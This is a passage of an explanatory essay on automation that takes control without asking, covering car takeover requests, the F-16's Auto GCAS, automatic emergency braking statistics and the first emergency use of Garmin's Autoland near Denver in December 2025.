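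These findings are easier to reconcile if the first measures what people can do under time pressure and the second measures what they choose to do without it. heise's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car* reports a related finding from the Fraunhofer institute where Diederichs and colleagues did their experiment. A person resting with closed eyes is ready after about ten seconds, but a sleeping person needs at least two minutes, and a camera that only detects closed eyes can't distinguish between them.

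### When the driver does not answer

When a driver was unresponsive, Tomzig and colleagues' simulated car raised the seat and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five seconds. If the driver still hadn't taken over, the car stopped with an alarm sounding.

A car could also keep repeating the warning, slow down while it waits, or pull onto the shoulder. None of the experiments described here compared these responses directly, so the choice among them depends mostly on what each requires of the car and the driver.

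Repeating the warning helps a driver who missed it the first time but not one who is unconscious, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it covers 300 metres during a ten-second request.

Slowing down while waiting for the driver is safer. If the same car starts braking gently at 1.5 m/s² when it makes the request, it takes 20 seconds to cover those 300 metres and then stops. The driver has twice as long to respond, and the car avoids a collision even if they never do. But the braking disrupts the traffic behind, and an alert driver who was about to take over anyway has to accelerate again.

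Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes and steering that can hold the lane, but it leaves a stationary car in the path of other traffic. Tomzig and colleagues could not observe this danger because the rural road in their experiment was empty. Moving to the shoulder removes much of the danger, provided there is a shoulder and the car can change lanes safely without help. It also takes longer, which gives a confused driver more time to wake up and pull at the wheel.

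People's preferences also depend on where the car will stop. In an online survey for *The potential of napping in automated driving and user preferences*, Tomzig, Edelmann and colleagues told some respondents that the car would stop at a rest area if necessary and others that it would stop on the hard shoulder. Forty per cent intended to sleep during automated driving, and their preferences about being woken differed between the two cases. Advance consent to a safe stop may therefore mean little unless the owner knows where the car will stop.

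### Whether to withhold control

If touching the wheel is such weak evidence, a car could wait for something stronger before returning control. The UK study came close to testing this unintentionally. At UCL, drivers regained control by steering or pressing a pedal, but at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive" and a researcher then handed over control.

| | UCL: steering or pedal input | Loughborough: "Ready to drive" |
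|---|---|---|
| Put the handheld game away completely | 12.1% | 82.6% |
| Stopped the film on a mounted phone completely | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| Did not reach the target speed | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Mean takeover time after the handheld game | 4.58 s | 5.25 s |

Having to declare themselves ready may have prompted drivers to put the phone down, while delaying them by less than a second. But the sites used different simulators, and the Loughborough analysis covered only 24 people. In the roadworks scenario, drivers with no other task averaged 18.9 seconds to reach the target speed at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough. A difference that large suggests that the two groups differed in more than the spoken phrase.

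The declaration was also unreliable. More than half of the Loughborough participants who were watching a film said they were ready without having fully stopped it. A driver is less likely to say a phrase by accident than to tug the wheel by accident, but the phrase shows only that the driver believes they are ready. The researchers did not refuse anyone, so the study does not show how drivers react to a refusal.

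Liang and colleagues instead propose adjusting the timing of the request. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over and add a buffer, so a driver holding a puzzle book would get an earlier warning than one watching the road. They expect a longer buffer to improve takeovers up to a point and then make them worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The scheme depends on predicting the driver's response and the system's limit, and neither can be predicted when an obstacle appears suddenly.

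Refusing outright to give the driver control also makes sense only if the car has a safe alternative. If the car requests a takeover because it can't handle the road ahead, keeping control helps only if it can stop safely. If it can, delaying a planned handover by a few seconds while the driver puts down a phone seems a modest restriction.

A driver who grabs the wheel unprompted may have seen something the car hasn't detected. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of them, the vehicle was plainly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings don't show what the factory controller had detected. Still, a car that withheld control until the driver met its criteria could block a driver who had noticed a danger it had missed.

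## The service record of systems that act without asking

Systems that take control without requesting permission have been in daily use for years. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried software that pulls the aircraft out of a dive just before it would otherwise hit the ground, and many newer cars brake automatically when a collision is close. These systems have operated among people who are tired, frightened or bored, and for long enough for rare errors to appear.

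### How a fighter recovers itself

The fighter software is called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. The company's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

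Some of these pilots are disoriented, and others have fainted because a hard turn drained the blood from their brains. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reports that pilots who faint are unconscious for 12 seconds on average, then take 15 seconds to recover. A fighter in a steep dive may hit the ground long before those 27 seconds are over.

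*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) describes how the system works. An inertial navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The computer projects the aircraft's path, extracts a profile of the ground the aircraft could reach, and compares the two. It also models the recovery manoeuvre to determine whether the aircraft could still clear the ground if it started pulling up now.

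When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, an Air Force account, describes the recovery as an abrupt roll to upright and a pull of about 5 g, held until the aircraft clears the terrain. The pilot then regains control.

A simplified calculation, which is not the Air Force's own, shows how much height a recovery takes. If the aircraft dives at an angle $\theta$ with constant speed $V$ and pulls $n$ times the force of gravity, it loses

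$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}\right)$$

before it is level. At 250 metres per second (900 km/h) and 5 g, that is about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive and 750 metres from a 60-degree dive, plus whatever the aircraft loses while rolling upright. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for one dive and needlessly high for another.

According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, F-22 pilots set a fixed minimum altitude, whereas the F-16 and F-35 adjust the recovery height to the terrain as they fly. The F-22 pilot has in a sense given more specific advance consent, by choosing the altitude at which the system may take control.

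Auto GCAS acts without asking, but it leaves the pilot some authority. Lockheed Martin describes an override function, and Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that pilots can switch the system on or off during operations. It is therefore not hard protection. The override lets a conscious pilot who disagrees with the system overrule it, and it doesn't interfere with the rescue of an unconscious pilot, who can't use it.

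### Why the system waits

The designers ranked preventing a crash third and last among their requirements, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*. The first requirement is to do no harm, which means that the system must not cause a loss of control, push the aircraft past its limits or put the pilot in danger. The second is not to interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, air combat or close formation.

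Under this order of priorities, the designers must accept a crash if the system could prevent it only by intervening in manoeuvres that pilots fly safely every day. They seem to have given up little protection, since they designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record. That figure is an estimate, however, not a success rate measured in service.

To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Previous work had looked for a minimum height above the ground, but these tests showed that time was the better measure. Pilots felt that a recovery was premature if it started more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the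 ground.

Those 1.5 seconds must also cover the system's own errors. The terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery are all slightly inaccurate, so the computer needs a safety margin, and the engineers had to fit all of it within the time that pilots would tolerate. That is probably why better digital maps mattered so much to the project. The first version, which began development in 1984, used a radar altimeter instead of a map to judge its height and covered only some of the conditions in which an F-16 flies.

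The same tests led Niedober and colleagues to argue against warnings. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery. A warning that gives the pilot that long has to sound before the 1.5-second limit, so pilots consider it premature. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft loses about 217 metres of height every second. An automatic recovery can begin up to 325 metres above the last height at which recovery is possible without annoying the pilot, but a useful warning has to sound at least 433 metres above it. Better sensors cannot close that gap, because it comes from the pilot's reaction time.

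This is a stronger case for automatic action than the probability model provided, because that model assumed the same false alarm rate for warnings and actions. A warning must come earlier than an automatic recovery, so it will more often go to pilots who were about to pull up anyway. But the argument holds only if the system can wait until the last moment and still recover the aircraft reliably. Shapiro reports that the final development programme ran 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, the failure rate was below about one in 560 with 95% confidence.

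Evidence from service also indicated that warnings were not enough. A business case written for the US Defense Department in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite several generations of ground warning systems. Pete Mapes, the Air Force physician and pilot who wrote it, told Shapiro that an earlier analysis had been unusable because it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates.

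The version for older Marine Corps F/A-18 Hornets combines the two approaches. *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025), from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft development command, describes a system that first gives visual and audible warnings, then levels the wings and pulls up if the pilot doesn't respond. The computer can't adjust the engines because the Hornet has manual throttles. The Navy used 16 of the 64 test flights to look for false warnings and needless recoveries over desert and mountains, and reported only minor anomalies over the whole programme.

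Sixteen flights can reveal a system that interferes often, but are unlikely to reveal one that interferes once in a thousand flights. Yet the commander of one of the test squadrons said they had to be "absolutely certain it would not interfere with a mission".

### How many pilots it has saved

The most recent published breakdown dates from 2022 and lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by the system. The Aviationist repeated those figures in November 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s, presumably because one was a two-seater. If both counts refer to the same F-16s, the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

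Other official figures are slightly lower. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes a statement that 15 people are alive because of the system, but alongside a count of 11 F-16s, not 12. These counts probably differ because they were made at different times. The disagreement over the F-22s, however, is about what counts as a save.

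The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving the aircraft in all three F-22 incidents, while Lockheed Martin credits it in only one. Both count the June 2020 incident in Alaska, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled past vertical and was descending at about 600 mph when the software flew the aircraft out of the dive. In 2021, a pilot looking for another aircraft over the Pacific put the nose 42 degrees down at about 800 mph. The Safety Center credits the software with that recovery too, but Lockheed Martin follows a separate Defense Department review that did not credit it.

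In the third incident, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software never took control. It sounded an alert at 1,540 feet, and the pilot, who had not noticed the aircraft descending at 9,400 feet per minute, recovered it by hand at 1,430 feet. The Safety Center called this a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. That may be right, but the incident then shows the value of a warning, so at least one of the 15 rescues is not evidence for acting without asking.

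The best-documented rescue by automatic action happened in May 2016 during F-16 training in Arizona. A foreign trainee, known by the call sign Ocho, passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. By the time Ocho regained consciousness, the aircraft had begun to recover automatically. Ocho was confused for about a second, then also pulled back on the stick. Nobody in the air knew whether the trainee or the automatic system had righted the aircraft, and the instructor found out only from the cockpit recording after the flight.

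The pilots also helped with the recovery in two F-16 incidents over Nevada in 2020. Popular Science reports that both had fainted and came round during the automatic pull-up, and that the Safety Center credits the system with saving their lives. A pilot who pulls in the same direction as the system causes no conflict, but one who woke upside down and pushed the other way might, and could undo the recovery if the system allowed the override.

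Shapiro reports an official forecast that Auto GCAS would save ten lives and upwards of 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. By 2022, the system had already been credited with saving more than ten pilots, and the fleet had years of service left. The forecast may simply have been too low. A few of the credited pilots may have been able to recover in time by themselves, or some pilots may now fly in ways that make them need rescuing more often. A tally of saves isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the crash rate per flying hour before and after the system arrived would be more informative, if the kind of flying stayed the same.

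The tally also leaves out recoveries that saved nobody. In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, about 12%, or roughly 17 pilots, said they had experienced an activation. That is more than the 13 F-16 pilots whom Lockheed Martin counts as saved across the whole fleet. Some of the activations may have been demonstrations, some may have happened when the pilot was about to pull up, and some may have been needless. Thuloweit mentions that the test squadron works on fixes for problems found in the field, so the system has evidently not worked perfectly in service.

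### Why pilots accepted it

Fighter pilots opposed the idea at first. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community". *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash, and that interviewers heard the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". The system's backers eventually promoted it as improving combat capability as well as safety, because combat systems had a better chance of funding.

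Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS, using questionnaires, interviews and observation at air bases and pilots' gatherings. They asked the pilots which level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale was the most automation they would be comfortable with in the system. Most chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did to the human. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the project the same question, and 80% also chose level 7.

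The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey, by contrast, strongly preferred a machine that asked first. The difference is easier to understand given how little control the fighter system takes from its users. It acts for a few seconds, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up, and performs the same manoeuvre that pilots learn in training. The airline pilots were considering automation that might change a route or a descent in ways they had not foreseen. They also said they would give the machine more freedom when time was short, and the fighter system acts when very little time is left.

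Lyons and colleagues, who interviewed the same group of test pilots, found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust. Reliability, the familiar manoeuvre and a display that showed when the system was about to act also helped. Eleven pilots plotted how their trust had changed against the system's capability. They generally started by trusting it too little and ended just below the ideal line.

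These were favourable witnesses who had helped to develop the system, knew its engineers and had seen it work repeatedly. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results. Operational pilots usually have to accept the system without having seen it act. About 88% of the 142 pilots surveyed had never experienced an activation. Their advance consent rests on briefings, colleagues' reports and the system's reputation. These sources can be unreliable. For example, Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft had not been fitted with it.

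In the survey, pilots' trust depended on their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. In a separate analysis of responses from 142 F-16 pilots, those who considered the system easier to use also tended to consider it more useful, but the relationship was only moderate. That seems reasonable for a system that needs no operating, since a pilot can find it effortless and still see little use for it. Several of the test pilots said that it would be good for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

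Researchers began following operational pilots soon after the system entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year field study that would visit F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and record concerns as well as benefits. Following the same community over time is a better test of consent than asking test pilots before deployment, because operational pilots have more occasions to be annoyed by the system and less reason to excuse its faults.

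The test pilots disagreed about, among other things, how much warning the system should give. As the aircraft approaches the ground, two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides of the head-up display and meet when the automatic recovery begins. The chevrons let a pilot pull up before the machine does. They also show a pilot who wants to fly as low as possible precisely how much room is left. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

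Some pilots' answers supported the worry about misuse. Three of the 15 said that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. Inagaki argues that drivers are unlikely to rely on emergency braking because they gain so little by doing so. That argument is weaker for fighter pilots, because flying lower can be an advantage in combat.

### Russian and American fighters

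The MiG-29, a Soviet fighter, has a button that a disoriented pilot can press to make the autopilot return the aircraft to level flight. Unlike with Auto GCAS, the pilot starts the recovery and the machine only carries it out. Pressing the button leaves no doubt about consent, but it cannot help a pilot who has fainted or doesn't realise that anything is wrong, as in all three F-22 incidents.

A single button is not enough to show that Russian designers trust the pilot and American designers trust the machine, and a few test pilots told Koltai and colleagues nearly the opposite. They suggested that pilots from Soviet or other non-Western air forces might comply with an automatic system more readily than Americans, because they were used to following commands from ground control stations. All 15 participants were born in the United States, and the researchers could not recruit any foreign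 pilots, so this is one air force's opinion of others.

The US Navy has been much slower than the Air Force to adopt automatic ground collision avoidance, although both services faced the same danger. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes a statement in Navy budget documents that the technology "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades. Congress had called for safety improvements to the aircraft in its defence legislation for 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy was about to start fitting the system to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers, some 12 years after the first F-16s had it. A count of rescues leaves out the pilots who died in aircraft without the system, but any assessment of whether to wait for better evidence should take those deaths into account.

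### Warning and braking in cars

Unlike the fighter record, the record for cars allows a large comparison between systems that only warn and systems that also act. Carmakers sold forward collision warning both by itself and with automatic emergency braking, so researchers can compare the crash rates of the two groups of cars.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published one of the first large comparisons of cars that had the optional systems with cars of the same models that did not. It used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. In 2022, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US government pool their data, made a similar comparison using about 47 million vehicles. Both measured how much less often cars with the systems ran into the back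 of another car.

| Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Warning alone | Warning plus braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| PARTS, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| PARTS, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

The two studies agree closely on braking and less closely on warnings, as one would expect if the benefit of a warning depends on how drivers respond. Both found that adding braking nearly doubled the benefit or increased it further. PARTS's January 2025 update found that braking systems had improved, reducing crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only about 9%.

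These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of drivers who respond to a warning in time, which the probability model had to assume. In that model, the share equals the benefit of warning divided by the benefit of braking. It is 0.27 / 0.50, or 54%, using Cicchino's figures for all crashes, and 0.16 / 0.49, or 33%, using those from PARTS. The worked example used 70%. With the lower shares and the example's other numbers unchanged, braking becomes the better design once a crash is about 160 to 230 times as bad as the extra harm of a needless brake, instead of 350 times.

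This estimate assumes that cars that only warn detect danger as well as cars that brake, but the warning-only cars may have cheaper sensors or older software. The buyers may differ too. Someone who pays extra for a safety system may drive more carefully, or drive more in heavy traffic, and optional systems often come in packages with other equipment. Statistical adjustments for age, sex and location remove only some of these differences. Such differences affect the comparison with unequipped cars most, but they can also affect the comparison between warning and braking.

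### Braking for no reason

Studies of prevented crashes don't count the times a car brakes by itself on an empty road. Most of the evidence on this unneeded braking comes from drivers' complaints to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

In February 2022, the regulator opened two investigations after complaints of sudden braking. One covered about 1.7 million Hondas and followed 278 complaints about emergency braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. The regulator upgraded that investigation in 2024 and extended it to nearly three million cars. The other covered about 416,000 Teslas and followed 354 complaints in nine months. The Tesla complaints concerned braking while driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control was in use, so they are weaker evidence about a system that acts only in emergencies.

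The complaints amount to about one for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. Neither figure measures how often the systems intervene needlessly, because most drivers who feel an unexplained jolt probably don't write to a regulator, and publicity about a fault prompts complaints from some who otherwise wouldn't. A driver may also report braking as needless when the car was responding to something the driver didn't see. The true rate could be many times higher than the complaint rate, and complaints alone aren't enough to determine which of two models is worse.

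Crash statistics can also hide the harm from needless braking. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the police record a front-to-rear crash with the following car as the striking vehicle. A study that counts only how often equipped cars strike others will leave this crash out. Some field studies use crashes in which a car was struck from behind to estimate how much that kind of car is exposed to traffic. If needless braking adds to those crashes, these studies will overestimate the equipped cars' exposure and make the system look more effective than it is.

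The F-16's designers avoided much of this problem by having the system wait until the last 1.5 seconds to intervene. Waiting is less reliable in a car, because the car's system has to predict what other drivers will do, while the F-16's compares the aircraft's path with a map of fixed terrain. A car also has traffic behind it, so a needless intervention can injure someone, whereas in the fighter it would only irritate the pilot.

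### Drivers who switch the machine off

Owners who dislike a system can withdraw their consent by switching it off. In a study published in 2018, Ian Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues checked the settings of nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane departure warning and lane-keeping systems were on in only 51%.

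An earlier check of Hondas found a wider gap. Of 184 cars with both systems, all but one had forward collision warning switched on, while only about a third had lane departure warning on. The difference is probably due to how often the systems react. A lane system may react every time a driver drifts towards a line or changes lanes without signalling, whereas a collision warning is silent on most journeys. A general dislike of automation can't explain the gap, because most of these owners kept collision warning on with lane departure warning off.

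Those cars are now about ten years old, and newer lane systems may be less irritating. Even so, the gap is a useful correction to the simulator studies, whose participants could not switch anything off. If half its owners disable a lane system, it prevents about half as many crashes as it would if everyone used it, and perhaps fewer if those owners are the ones who drift most often.

A setting is still an imprecise record of what an owner wants. Checks at a dealership can't show whether the owner, another driver or a mechanic changed it, or whether the system was off because of one bad experience or many. A system that is switched on doesn't prove consent either, because emergency braking usually comes switched on, and a driver who has never felt it act may not know that the car has it.

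## The first emergency use of an automatic landing system

Automatic braking and Auto GCAS return control within seconds. Emergency Autoland, which the avionics company Garmin makes for small aircraft, can keep control for 20 minutes or more while it chooses an airport, flies there and lands, so a pilot who is awake has plenty of time to object. In the system's only recorded emergency landing, two pilots who were awake let it continue.

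The idea for Garmin's automatic landing system came from an accident in which nobody on board could have objected to a machine taking control. On 25 October 1999, a Learjet crashed near Aberdeen, South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and the five other people on board. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the pilots had not answered air traffic controllers for nearly four hours, and F-16 pilots who intercepted the jet saw that its front windows looked frosted over. Investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots, but they couldn't determine why the crew hadn't received enough oxygen. The crash haunted Phil Straub, then a software engineer at Garmin and now head of its aviation division. By about 2011, Garmin had the navigation, speech and autopilot technology to attempt a system that could land an aircraft whose pilots were incapacitated.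 The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the system in May 2020.

### How the system takes over

Autoland can start after erratic flying, after an emergency descent, or when somebody presses a button. The table draws on *Hands off*, an account of a test flight in a single-engine Piper from the US pilots' association AOPA, and *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the British Civil Aviation Authority. Emergency descent takes up two rows because it has two possible causes.

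| Trigger | What the system does first | When the landing sequence starts |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft banks too steeply, or flies too fast or too slowly | Nudges the controls, then levels the wings if the pilot keeps fighting it | The pilot leaves the levelling mode on for some time |
| The pilot touches nothing for a long time | Displays "Are you alert?", then descends to breathable air if nobody touches the panel | The descent ends without a response |
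| The cabin loses pressure | Starts the emergency descent at once | The descent ends and nobody has cancelled it |
| Someone presses the button | Waits up to ten seconds, depending on the aircraft | The wait ends |

When Autoland starts automatically, the pilot has a further two minutes to cancel it before it begins to manoeuvre. Passengers can also reach the activation button, which in the Piper is under a guard on the instrument panel. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*, reports that passengers in the Epic can activate the system from several places in the cabin.

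The question "Are you alert?" checks the pilot's condition and doesn't ask for permission. After a pressure loss, it is less clear what counts as an answer. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system checks for pilot responsiveness after the descent. The British notice mentions only whether anyone has deactivated the descent mode. The difference matters because a crew busy with oxygen masks, checklists and the radio may not touch anything the computer registers as a response.

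Once active, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday on the pilot's last frequency. The aircraft normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. A second message then includes the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. The programmed wording is the same however Autoland was activated. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), an instruction to controllers, treats such a transmission as a declaration of emergency, so Autoland can declare an emergency without the pilot.

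The software ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. The ranking is based on runway length, wind, weather and terrain, and favors airports with a control tower. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach. The software can switch to another airport if the weather deteriorates. To land, it lowers the flaps and landing gear, then brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

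A single press of the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the control yoke cancels Autoland at any time. The display then shows passengers how to restart it, in case one of them cancelled it by accident (King Air Magazine, 2025). The override is very easy for anyone to use, but it doesn't check whether that person is fit to fly. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator, Franklin (2021) explains that a pilot who has been short of oxygen can take back control after recovering sufficiently. However, only the pilot judges whether they have recovered enough, and a lack of oxygen impairs judgement.

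Autoland also leaves out much of what a pilot would do. It can't detect other aircraft, or people and vehicles on the runway, and it has no link to the TCAS collision-avoidance system. It doesn't follow controllers' instructions and may land against the flow of traffic. If the runway is blocked, it won't go around (abandon the landing and climb away). Some older software versions may choose a closed runway. Controllers therefore have to clear the airspace and the runway.

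### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It carried two pilots and no passengers. A workshop had installed Autoland in the aircraft that February. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The emergency descent mode engaged, followed by Autoland.

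AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* describes what people heard on the radio. A synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the destination airport, heard the automatic broadcasts on the emergency frequency. Barstad then heard a pilot, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure. The tower controller told another aircraft that the King Air had no radio, cleared the King Air to land on any runway in case anyone could hear, and closed the airport. The King Air flew a wide circle, landed and stopped on the runway.

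Some early reports accepted the automatic announcement as accurate. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) at first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, then corrected this on 23 December. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* left the pilot's condition open and mentioned that the emergency response had puzzled the local fire department because neither person on board needed treatment. One reader still congratulated a passenger for pressing the button, although there was no passenger and, by the operator's account, nobody had pressed it.

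Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said in a statement that the pilots had put on their masks immediately and that the system had engaged automatically. He said they had decided to leave it on because of cloud, mountains, active icing, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems, and that they had monitored it and were ready to take over. He added that the reports of incapacitation came solely from the automatic messages.

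The statement is the only detailed account of the pilots' reasoning, and it comes from a company with an interest in defending them. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the case in January 2026. The voice that Barstad heard is better evidence for part of the account because it dates from the flight. It supports the reported pressure loss and shows that at least one pilot was conscious, but it doesn't show when or why the pilots decided to leave Autoland on.

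The aircraft flew again the next day, which was one reason some readers of Niles's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* suspected that the crew had simply wanted to try the system. But that flight was at 11,000 feet, low enough not to need a pressurised cabin, so it is consistent with a real fault.

### What the pilots agreed to

The pilots agreed by not cancelling, and no one could have told from the automatic broadcasts alone whether they had made that decision or were unconscious. They had much longer to decide than a driver facing a ten-second countdown. If the system followed the sequence in the British notice, they could have cancelled throughout the emergency descent, for two minutes afterwards, and during the flight to the airport. It is unlikely that the aircraft flew itself for that long without either pilot noticing. Not cancelling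 is therefore fairly good evidence that they knowingly let it continue, although they may instead have been in shock or unsure how to cancel.

It is less clear how well informed they were. The Air Current found that the supplement to the King Air's flight manual describes Autoland only in general terms and doesn't mention that it can't go around. The FAA's overview lists many of the system's limits but not that one. The British notice includes it, but a crew in Colorado had little reason to read that notice. The Air Current also couldn't establish whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots who monitor Autoland. Unless the crew had learned about the limits elsewhere, they were as poorly informed as many of Olson and Sarter's pilots.

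The all-or-nothing design also combined things the pilots might have wanted to choose separately. To keep the automatic landing, they had to accept a false announcement about themselves and the loss of normal radio communication. Max Trescott, a pilot flying nearby, recorded one of them saying they could speak only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio pointed out that the system wouldn't let them switch frequencies unless they cancelled it.

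Garmin had designed Autoland's controls for passengers rather than pilots. Straub told The Air Current that one of the company's biggest worries was "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do", so the touchscreen lets passengers talk to air traffic controllers while keeping their hands away from the flight controls. In the Piper that AOPA tested, Autoland also removed the engine gauges and much of the flight information from the displays. If the King Air's displays changed in the same way, its pilots lost readings that might have helped explain the fault, because a King Air pressurises its cabin with air from the engines.

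A button that meant "the crew is conscious, continue the landing" could have corrected the broadcast and restored the radios and gauges. It would also have let the crew agree to the landing explicitly instead of by staying silent.

### A safety case for unconscious pilots

Airliners that land automatically in fog have duplicate or triplicate autopilots and height sensors, and use specially equipped runways. The target is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Straub told The Air Current that meeting that target would have put Autoland out of reach for much of the small-aircraft fleet. Garmin argued that a system for emergencies only could meet a lower standard, because people whose pilot has collapsed have little chance without it. The American and European regulators generally agreed, but neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed.

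Whether Autoland makes a crash less likely depends on the pilot's condition, as a short calculation (not Garmin's) shows. Suppose Autoland has a one in 100 chance of failing in a way that would cause a crash. If the only pilot is unconscious, a crash without Autoland is almost certain, so even an unreliable system is worth using. Autoland would save 99 of every 100 aircraft that would otherwise crash. But if two healthy pilots would crash only once in 1,000 such emergencies, handing the flight to Autoland would make a crash ten times as likely.

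Healthy pilots can also monitor the system and take over if it fails. If they catch a share $c$ of the failures in time, leaving it on is safer than flying the aircraft themselves when

$$q(1-c) < r$$

With these invented numbers, the crew must catch more than 90% of the failures. The operator in effect claimed that icing and mountains made $r$ unusually high and that the pilots' readiness to take over made $c$ high. The second claim depends on the pilots knowing the system's limits. For example, Autoland does not go around when the runway is blocked, so a crew that expects it to may wait for it to climb instead of taking over.

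The flight manual supplement follows the assumption behind the certification, limiting Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibiting its use in normal operations. It therefore does not permit two alert pilots to use the system in an emergency such as cabin depressurisation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate the system, and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency", which seems less strict than the supplement.

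Pilots have received mixed advice on when to use Autoland. Franklin advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for emergencies besides pilot incapacitation as well. AOPA suggested in 2020 that it could help a pilot running out of fuel in bad weather.

The restriction also fits poorly with how the system works. After a pressure loss, Autoland can start by itself when the pilots are healthy but haven't cancelled the descent. They then arguably breach the supplement just by leaving it on. Buffalo River answers that the pilot in command may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

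### Whether the crew should have cancelled

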